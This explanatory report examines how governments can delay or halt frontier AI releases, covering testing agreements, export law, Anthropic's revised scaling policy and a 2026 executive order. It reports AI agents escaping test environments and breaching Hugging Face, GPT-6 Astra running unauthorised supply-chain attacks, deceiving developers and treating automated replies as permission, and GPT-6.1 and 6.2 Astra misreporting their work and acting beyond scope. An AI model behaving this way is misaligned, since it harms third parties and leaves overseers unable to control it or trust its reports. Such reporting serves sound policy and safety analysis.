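# How governments can work with AI developers and keep the power to delay or halt dangerous releases

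## What it takes to delay or stop a model release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models, and each company normally decides when to release its own, which means making it available to anyone outside the company. Governments have started to want a say in that decision. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law halts dangerous systems, describes Anthropic's top model of June 2026 as so good at finding software flaws and at reasoning about biology and chemistry that it was useful to people who defend networks or develop drugs but dangerous in other hands.

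*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) says that the provider knows the model best, and before release nobody else can run the model without the developer's permission. Officials therefore need developers to hand over unreleased models and explain them, but what officials learn may give them a reason to stop the release. Developers can foresee this, especially since June 2026, when an export-control order led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

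### The stages of a release

A government can hold a model back at five points, and the evidence improves as the options narrow.

The earliest point at which a government can stop a model is training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to government oversight be allowed to train models above a set amount of computing power. Stopping a model at this stage is safest because the dangerous model never exists, but the decision is also the least informed. Nobody can test a model that hasn't been trained, and computing power is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do.

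The next stage is internal use, in which the developer's own staff and automated agents work with the model. This is not strictly a release, but harm can start at this stage. According to Perez, in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools on their own) escaped from an internal test of hacking skills onto the open internet, and some 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A government that could only block releases could not have stopped this test, because it was internal.

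A limited preview opens the model to selected customers or partners. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, began in early April 2026 with roughly fifty partner organisations. General access opens the model to everybody, usually through an app or an API (an interface that passes customers' requests to a model on the developer's servers). In both cases the developer can still cut off access because, as Rozenshtein points out, the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make it up) never leave those servers.

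Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and no order can reverse that. Perez draws the reasons from the experience of the US Federal Trade Commission, which has ordered companies to delete models built on unlawfully collected data. Weights can be copied quickly, further training can disguise a derivative model, and an outsider cannot readily confirm that a model has been deleted. When the commission ordered the photo-app company Everalbum to delete its face-recognition models in 2021, it had to rely on the company's own sworn statement, even though it was dealing with a single, known company. Copies of a published model may be on machines in many countries. Ordering hosting sites to remove the files would slow further copying but would not recover the copies already made.

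### The levers, in order of force

| Lever | Who must act | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An official asks; the developer decides | The official, who has only persuasion |
| Testing agreement | The developer and a government testing body both sign | Nobody, formally: the testers report what they find |
| Procurement or export pressure | A purchasing or export agency | In practice the developer, which must win back the contract or obtain the licence |
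| Court order | An official files; a judge decides | The official |
| Emergency order | An official with statutory power | The official needs grounds, but the developer must go to court to undo the order |
| Licensing | The developer applies; an authority approves | The developer |

Under a request or a testing agreement, the developer still decides whether to release a model. Two government bodies test frontier models: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain (UK AISI). An agreement with one of them gives the government information about what a model can do and how well its safeguards withstand jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to do what those safeguards should prevent. Officials can use a bad result to argue for delay, but it does not give them the power to halt, meaning legal authority to delay, restrict,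 suspend or withdraw a model against the developer's wishes.

Governments can use procurement and export law to withhold things a developer needs from the state. In 2026 the US government tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Rozenshtein considers legally dubious. Export law is a stronger tool. The Commerce Department can send a company an is-informed letter, a private notice that a stated export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment of ordinary rulemaking. The department had earlier used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. An is-informed letter takes effect about as quickly as an emergency order, so the table's ranking is rough here.

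If the government needs a court order to halt a dangerous activity, its officials have to make the case. Under the US workplace-safety statute, Perez writes, an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to petition a district court. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a mere "possibility" of irreparable harm is not enough for a preliminary injunction. An emergency order takes effect before any court has ruled on it, so in practice the burden shifts to the company, which has to go to court to challenge it. The Clean Air Act, for example, lets the environmental regulator issue such an order for up to sixty days where a suit is impracticable.

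Licensing, or preclearance, is the strongest option because a developer cannot release a model without approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes approval requirements for training, releasing weights and providing API access. The developer must first make a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. When it is unclear whether a model is safe, licensing prevents its release, whereas a judge asked to order a halt would allow it.

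### Information, authority and speed

A halt needs all three at once, and different people tend to hold them. The developer has most of the information. Outside evaluators have some, but their work may be getting harder. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful.

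Legal authority to stop an AI system is scarce. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. No US instrument written for AI lets an official halt a system in operation. Older statutes may still apply to a model, as export law did, but Congress wrote them for other purposes.

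A new power to issue orders may not be enough, though, because it doesn't give a government the technical means to stop a system. Perez also had two language models from rival laboratories classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Clear legal authority was mostly what was missing for deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, while for vehicles, robots and autonomous agents it was mostly the technical means. The incidents cover AI of all kinds, not just frontier releases, and the models may have misclassified some, so the percentages deserve less weight than the split between missing authority and missing means.

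Governments also need to act quickly. According to Perez, courts and agencies mostly act after an incident, and they are least able to deal with a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can respond. The release date sets a further deadline, because a finding that arrives even a day after a developer publishes the weights is of little use.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An official deciding whether to stop a release can err by blocking a safe model or by allowing a dangerous one, and making one mistake rarer tends to make the other more common. Perez illustrates this with escalator stop buttons. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. After an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider, the authority ordered prominent signs.

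A poorly designed halt can do harm that continues after it is lifted. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout of 2010, the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the suspension as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, which an appeals court later held was not contempt. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, drilling permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

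R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*, a commentary hostile to the June 2026 order, argues similarly that every AI model, like all software, will have vulnerabilities that need patching, and that a government that halted a model each time one surfaced would be treating routine engineering as a national emergency. That is surely right for ordinary flaws, but the argument is weaker for a flaw that would give a stranger a working cyber-weapon. A mistaken halt does real harm to customers and the company, but an official can lift it a week later, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once they are published.

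### Cooperation with a sanction behind it

Regulators in older industries have long depended on the companies they police, and the best-known theory of how to manage this dependence is responsive regulation. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) address a dispute over whether companies obey only under threat or can be persuaded. They argue that both threats and persuasion can motivate compliance, often in the same manager. Punishing everyone insults those who meant to comply and teaches an industry to resist, while relying only on persuasion lets dishonest companies take advantage. They cite Chester Bowles's estimate, from wartime price control in the United States, that about 20 per cent of firms would comply with any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the remaining 75 per cent would probably comply as long as the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible.

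One recommended strategy for regulators is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first, punishing a company that cheats, and forgiving it when it stops. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz modelled enforcement as a repeated game. Each round is a prisoner's dilemma, in which either side gains by cheating while the other cooperates, but both do badly if both cheat.

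Suppose a firm earns T in a round when it cheats a trusting regulator, R when both cooperate and P when both are hostile, with T above R and R above P. Suppose it also values each round at a fraction w of the one before. Steady cooperation is then worth R/(1 − w), while cheating throughout earns T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperation is worth at least as much as cheating if w is at least (T − R)/(T − P). A harsher sanction lowers P, which lowers that threshold and gives more firms reason to cooperate. But a firm that cares only about the present round will cheat however harsh the sanction, and a developer that expects one release to decide its place in the market may act much like that firm.

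Ayres and Braithwaite add an enforcement pyramid. Regulators start with persuasion, which they use most often, and can escalate to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and finally its revocation. A regulator whose only sanction is drastic can seldom use it. Few broadcasters, for example, will believe a regulator's threats if all it can do is take the station off the air. If the regulator has smaller sanctions as well as a severe one, persuasion should resolve most cases.

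The evidence for this is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a cluster of "benign big guns", regulators with enormous powers that they hardly ever used. But Braithwaite concedes in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that the data cannot show how effective those agencies were. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that the theory takes too little account of interest groups' influence.

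If the theory is roughly right, the US arrangements of 2026 for frontier models look poorly suited to it. They have voluntary agreements at the bottom, an export order near the top and little in between. The reward for cooperating is also uncertain. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) warns that joining the government's voluntary review framework does not guarantee that the government won't intervene, and that developers may know little about the classified threshold that brings a model into the framework. That secrecy could weaken a tit-for-tat approach, which works partly because the other player can see what earns punishment.

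### What threats do to disclosure

One objection to threats is that they make companies less willing to share information. Ayres and Braithwaite report from fieldwork in nursing homes and coal mines that inspectors who arrived like police got little information, while those who came as friendly persuaders got tips and files. But they argue that people also talk because they are afraid. A mine safety manager who shows an inspector the problem expects to be the person least likely to be punished, and would not have that reason to cooperate if the agency never punished anyone.

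Only part of this reply carries over to AI. An inspector can enter a nursing home and look around, but under a voluntary arrangement a government tester sees an unreleased model only if the developer provides it, and a developer can avoid a bad result by not running the test. A deeper problem is that nursing homes are penalized for misconduct, whereas a halt may follow an honest test result from a company that broke no rule and let officials look. Tit-for-tat is supposed to reward that company, but the halt keeps it from releasing its product. A government can ease this problem, though probably not remove it, by punishing concealment more heavily than bad test results and by keeping halts short and narrow.

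At least one developer has said it would accept government power to block a release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that government should be able to block a frontier model if third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein notes that he also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he wanted the testing to be mandatory. An essay is weak evidence of what a company will do with a launch at stake. Still, he did not dispute that officials should have the power, and his condition concerns how they would use it.

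### Jawboning

Jawboning is informal pressure by officials to obtain what they have not ordered, or could not order, by law. Braithwaite describes a milder practice at the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, which could revoke a station's licence but hardly ever did, relying instead on what a consumer advocate called "regulation by raised eyebrows". The Tribunal had statutory power behind its informal pressure, which under responsive regulation would count as a proper use of the base of the pyramid. Such pressure is harder to defend when it comes from an official who has no power over releases but can hurt the company through a contract or an export licence.

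Jawboning is quick, the two sides can tailor it to one feature or one group of customers, and it doesn't require publishing a finding that would alert attackers to a flaw. But there may be no order to appeal and no stated reason to examine, and outsiders cannot tell whether the developer agreed or gave in. Critics call a formally voluntary process that developers dare not refuse "de facto licensing". Such a process can hold back a model as firmly as a licensing statute would, but without the standards and deadlines that a legislature could write into one.

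Official labels are therefore a poor guide to how much force a government used. Six questions do better:

1. What did the government know about the model, and who told it?
2. Under what legal authority did it act, if any?
3. How fast could it act, and was that before the release or after?
4. How narrowly could it act: on one capability, on some customers, or only on the whole model?
5. Who could review the decision, and what would bring the halt to an end?
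6. Did developers share more with the government afterwards, or less?

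## Company promises, government testing agreements and self-imposed delays

Governments began by asking companies for promises. In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test models for security risks before release, partly with outside experts, and protect model weights from theft. Other companies, including Apple, signed later. The promises gave no official the power to hold back a model if a company broke them.

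Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public evidence to grade each company against a rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The top six (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) each scored at least 60 per cent, and all belonged to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Because the grades relied on public evidence, they partly measure how much a company publishes, and a company that tested carefully but published nothing would have scored badly.

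The researchers attribute much of the uncertainty to the scheme's design. Nobody set up a way to monitor the companies or report their actions to the public, and the wording was often so vague that it is hard to tell what would count as keeping a promise. Neither a low score nor OpenAI's high one therefore proves whether a company kept its promises.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) are more specific. Sixteen organisations signed them in May 2024, and others had joined by February 2025. Each agreed to publish a safety framework describing which severe risks it would consider intolerable. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep those risks below set thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international report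 on AI safety, welcomed the pledge.

The companies formally promised to halt, but they kept the decision for themselves. They agreed to work with governments and others to define the thresholds. They did not give any government the right to declare that a model had crossed one.

### What a testing agreement gives a government

Testing agreements let officials examine a model themselves instead of relying on what a company publishes. CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

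Under these agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers want these versions because safeguards can hide what a model can do. A model that refuses to write a cyber-weapon may still be able to write one if jailbroken. Staff from other agencies can join the tests, and they give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. Some tests can take place in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

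UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it also has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In late 2024, UK AISI and its US counterpart published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Government testing can help a developer find security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, which helped its team learn how the system was built. The team later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. At first the flaws looked useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions take control of an AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have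 controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged into.

OpenAI plainly wanted to know about those flaws and could fix them without giving up the product. Cooperation is harder when testers find that the model itself is too capable or too unreliable to release, because the remedy may then be a delay.

The public accounts of these agreements don't specify who may publish a finding or whether the developer can veto publication. In practice, UK AISI publishes many of its own reports, sometimes weeks after a release, and OpenAI itself made the ChatGPT Agent case public. Outsiders know much less about CAISI's tests of unreleased models.

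Neither body can stop a release. NIST describes the intended result as "voluntary product improvements", and UK AISI's role is to evaluate models and reveal risks. If testers object, they can only tell the developer and warn colleagues in government. The June 2026 executive order added a 30-day window for federal access, which is also voluntary.

Testing also carries risks. UK AISI tests models' hacking ability with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. In one such test, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In a later post, UK AISI examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. The institute has since changed its security arrangements. A developer asked to hand over a model without safeguards can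 now reasonably ask how the government will contain it.

### What UK AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its release on 3 September 2026. The institute gave the model a security task in a simulation and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. It wanted to see whether Astra would attack software outside the task's scope.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of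 the environment were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

Astra often requested permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A safeguard that relies on the model requesting permission would therefore be weak if no person reviews the requests.

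OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one most likely to act as its developers and users intend. The company had built a trap from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

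OpenAI found Astra much safer than its predecessor, while UK AISI found it more than four times as likely to complete an unauthorised attack. Both results can be right, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI had drawn on the Hugging Face breach when it strengthened Astra's safeguards, so good behaviour in a test modelled on that breach may be weak evidence of how Astra would behave in a different setting. A model may also behave differently when it notices that it is being tested, which weakens both sets of results. UK AISI called this the main limitation of its results, and OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem in Astra's system card, the safety document it publishes with a model.

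OpenAI released Astra anyway. Outsiders had some warning, because Gooding reported at the release, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, that independent testers had found scope violations and monitoring gaps. UK AISI published its own report more than three weeks later, on 28 September. AISI said that OpenAI's standard safeguards were designed to block the behaviour, but that isolating and monitoring the model might also be necessary. OpenAI was already doing part of this, having announced monitoring that could stop a suspicious task.

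On the day UK AISI published, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it too went beyond its authorised tasks. OpenAI attributed the decision to its internal tests, and UK AISI's published figures were for the earlier model, so the timing does not show that government testing led to the halt.

On 1 December, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its eventual successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the testers had not planted a way in, so the models had to devise their own techniques. A typical GPT-6.2 run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6.

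The results didn't prove that the models could break into any well-defended company. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a faulty router setting gave the attackers a better starting position than intended. Still, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Both models were already on the market by then, and the government's advice went to the organisations that might face an attack.

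### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A developer can also make promises to itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, used if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a stated capability level, such as being able to help make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and deployment.

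Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, starting with the difficulty of knowing when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models by then passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

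The company also said that it could not meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited a study in which RAND, a research organisation, concluded that stopping the most skilled state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in as models grew more capable. Instead, it said, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

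Competition was the reason that drew the most attention. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues that if one careful company pauses, a less careful one may take the lead, which would leave the world no safer.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals. These goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade itself against them in public. It also promises a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, though Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require this. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes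 that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

The critics' complaint was about trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous, and asks how far this broke a promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, called the policy "empty" and said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence from inside the company, replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. It concedes that people could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise.

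These promises have had some effect, so calling them "empty" goes too far. Anthropic built better filters against chemical and biological misuse to meet its own standard, and activated them in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's. Anthropic also credits such policies with helping to shape the laws of California and New York and the EU's Code of Practice. But the critics are right about the pledge to pause, which would have mattered most if stopping became expensive. Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the higher levels, where it expected the safeguards to be hardest to meet. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic signed and which makes no exception for cases where competitors keep going.

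Anthropic's doubts about thresholds are also a problem for governments. If a company cannot tell whether its own model has crossed a threshold, an official who wants to halt the model will probably be relying on disputed evidence too.

### Delays that companies chose

Companies have nonetheless held back models without being ordered to. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. The US government first used export law against Anthropic's models two months later, so no such order forced the decision. UK AISI tested the model and found a significant improvement in its ability to carry out multi-step cyber-attacks, which gave outsiders some evidence that the danger was real. But Anthropic chose the partners, and nobody outside the company had the authority to review that choice or decide when the restriction should end.

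A limited preview is also a form of restraint that is fairly easy for a company to accept, because it can keep serving its partners and learning from their use. Anthropic used the approach again in September, when it launched Claude Fable 5.1 and reserved Mythos 5.1 for hand-picked organisations, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a personal blog post.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some for its Astra model. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions until 28 August, when it restarted the main one. On 1 September it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models with that rating. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without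 human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them.

The rating did not block the release. OpenAI at first restricted Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and further filters backed up those refusals. OpenAI judged Astra against a standard it had written itself and concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

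Another pause began on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to be offline exploited a configuration error and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use of tools.

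OpenAI paused training of its frontier AI model for 11 days over security concerns, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. As part of its security work, OpenAI set AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape isolation and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. It has since cut off internet access while it trains its most advanced models, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports.

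Outsiders had more opportunity than usual to check this work. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. They announced this in late October, about three weeks after training had resumed. Their findings could help OpenAI repair its systems, but came too late for the public to use in judging whether it was safe to restart on 1 October.

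Of these decisions, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was the biggest sacrifice, because OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. Internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report its actions accurately. It also continued with unauthorised work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain said that OpenAI had reduced the model's tendency to give up on difficult tasks, but that a more persistent model may also be more willing to push past its limits.

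OpenAI had several outside reasons to be careful that week. Another of its models had broken into an Australian health database, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had recently called for slower development, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was a day away. These circumstances don't show that the safety concerns were a pretext, and a company worried only about its image might have preferred to launch a new product at the conference. But outsiders couldn't check the decision. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the *Journal*'s report did not identify, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

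Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card rated the model's alignment as similar to GPT-6 Astra's, but OpenAI found it more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may well have been much better than GPT-6.1, but without comparable results for both, outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem OpenAI had solved.

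### Why competition can undo restraint

These delays were useful. OpenAI closed security holes its models could have used to escape, and it withheld from the public a model it considered deceptive. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders some time to find and repair flaws before attackers could get similar help. The delays were also much narrower and quicker than most legal orders, because the companies knew which feature or training run worried them.

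Rivals limited how long that value could last. By early May 2026, UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and called it one of the strongest models it had assessed on cyber tasks. It was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. Anthropic could control who used Mythos Preview, but not who could use a rival's model with comparable skills.

Because of open-weight models, a company that restricts its own model can delay wide access to similar abilities by months at most. UK AISI estimated in July that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer estimate held for Mythos Preview, a model with similar abilities would be free to download between August and November 2026. That is a rough projection,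 and the institute's joint test with CAISI found that another open model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading US systems.

Commercial competition adds to the pressure, because a company that holds back a product risks losing customers and investors to one that doesn't. GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI promoted the model partly by saying it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. There is no evidence that the debut or the fundraising determined the release date.

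Developers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, because each would lose ground by waiting alone and none can be sure the others will wait. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. The White House Accord of September 2026 brought several rivals into one agreement, but it too is voluntary. A rule that applied to all of them would remove much of the disadvantage of waiting, provided it also covered developers abroad and those that publish their weights.

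## The June 2026 executive order and its unpublished review framework

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed officials to create a process for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Participation is voluntary, so the order does little to help a company that delays a release while its rivals go ahead. But it gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, a central role in deciding which models deserve official attention.

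### What Section 3 provides

Section 3 of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains the rules on frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, 60 days to develop a test and design a framework around that test.

The test is a classified benchmarking process that, unlike a computing-power threshold, measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that passes a set threshold counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director. The wording doesn't make clear whether the NSA's director sets the threshold, applies it to each model or does both. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to learn how its model scored.

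Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, with safeguards for confidentiality and intellectual property and against insider threats. The developer and the government also jointly choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't define a trusted partner, but it separately directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

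Joint selection would give officials a say they lacked in Project Glasswing, where Anthropic chose the partners. The order doesn't specify whose choice prevails if the two sides disagree. It also doesn't set a standard that a model must meet, specify what happens if the tests alarm officials, or provide a way for a developer to contest a designation. Officials who want to delay a release must persuade the developer or find legal authority elsewhere.

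Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the administration would have needed a statute to create such a requirement lawfully, either an existing one, which the order does not rely on, or a new one from Congress.

The disclaimer is also limited to Section 3, and Section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. The disclaimer therefore did not stop the Commerce Department from using export law against Anthropic's models less than two weeks later. Under Section 5, the order also creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer that felt coerced would need some other legal ground to sue.

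### When the 30 days end

Press accounts commonly describe the 30 days as a review that ends with public release. Fortune (2026) described it that way on the day of the signing, as did WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Forlini (2026) did the same two months later in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

The order instead counts the days back from the start of a limited preview, which may come weeks before general access. Government access can last up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners".

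Suppose a developer plans to give its partners a 28-day preview before general access. The table compares how early government access could start under the common reading, the signed order and the draft that Trump declined to sign in May, which allowed up to 90 days.

| Version | Government access starts | Partner preview starts |
|---|---|---|
| Common reading | 30 days before general access | 28 days before general access |
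| Signed order | 58 days before general access | 28 days before general access |
| May draft | 118 days before general access | 28 days before general access |

Under the order's wording, officials can have the model for a month before the partners get it, rather than the two days implied by the common reading. That gives them time to report a flaw before anyone else outside the company can use the model. To allow the full month, the developer must either have a version ready for testing four weeks earlier than the common reading implies or postpone its preview. An earlier version may also differ more from the one the developer sells. If the developer keeps training the model in the meantime, the government's test results may no longer apply to it.

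Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer officials a week. The whole process could take longer than thirty days, because the order doesn't say how long a preview may last. If a developer skips the preview and releases a model to everyone at once, the two readings have the same effect.

In practice, officials may be following something closer to the common reading. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in August they encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing that late would make the results more relevant to the finished product but leave less time to act on them.

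### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign the earlier draft on 21 May. Its Section 3, as published in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, is nearly identical to the June order's and includes the same disclaimer about licensing. The main difference is the draft's 90-day period, which ended at the same point as in the June order, release to other trusted partners. WIRED reported that the draft would have required companies to provide access, but the published text made access voluntary.

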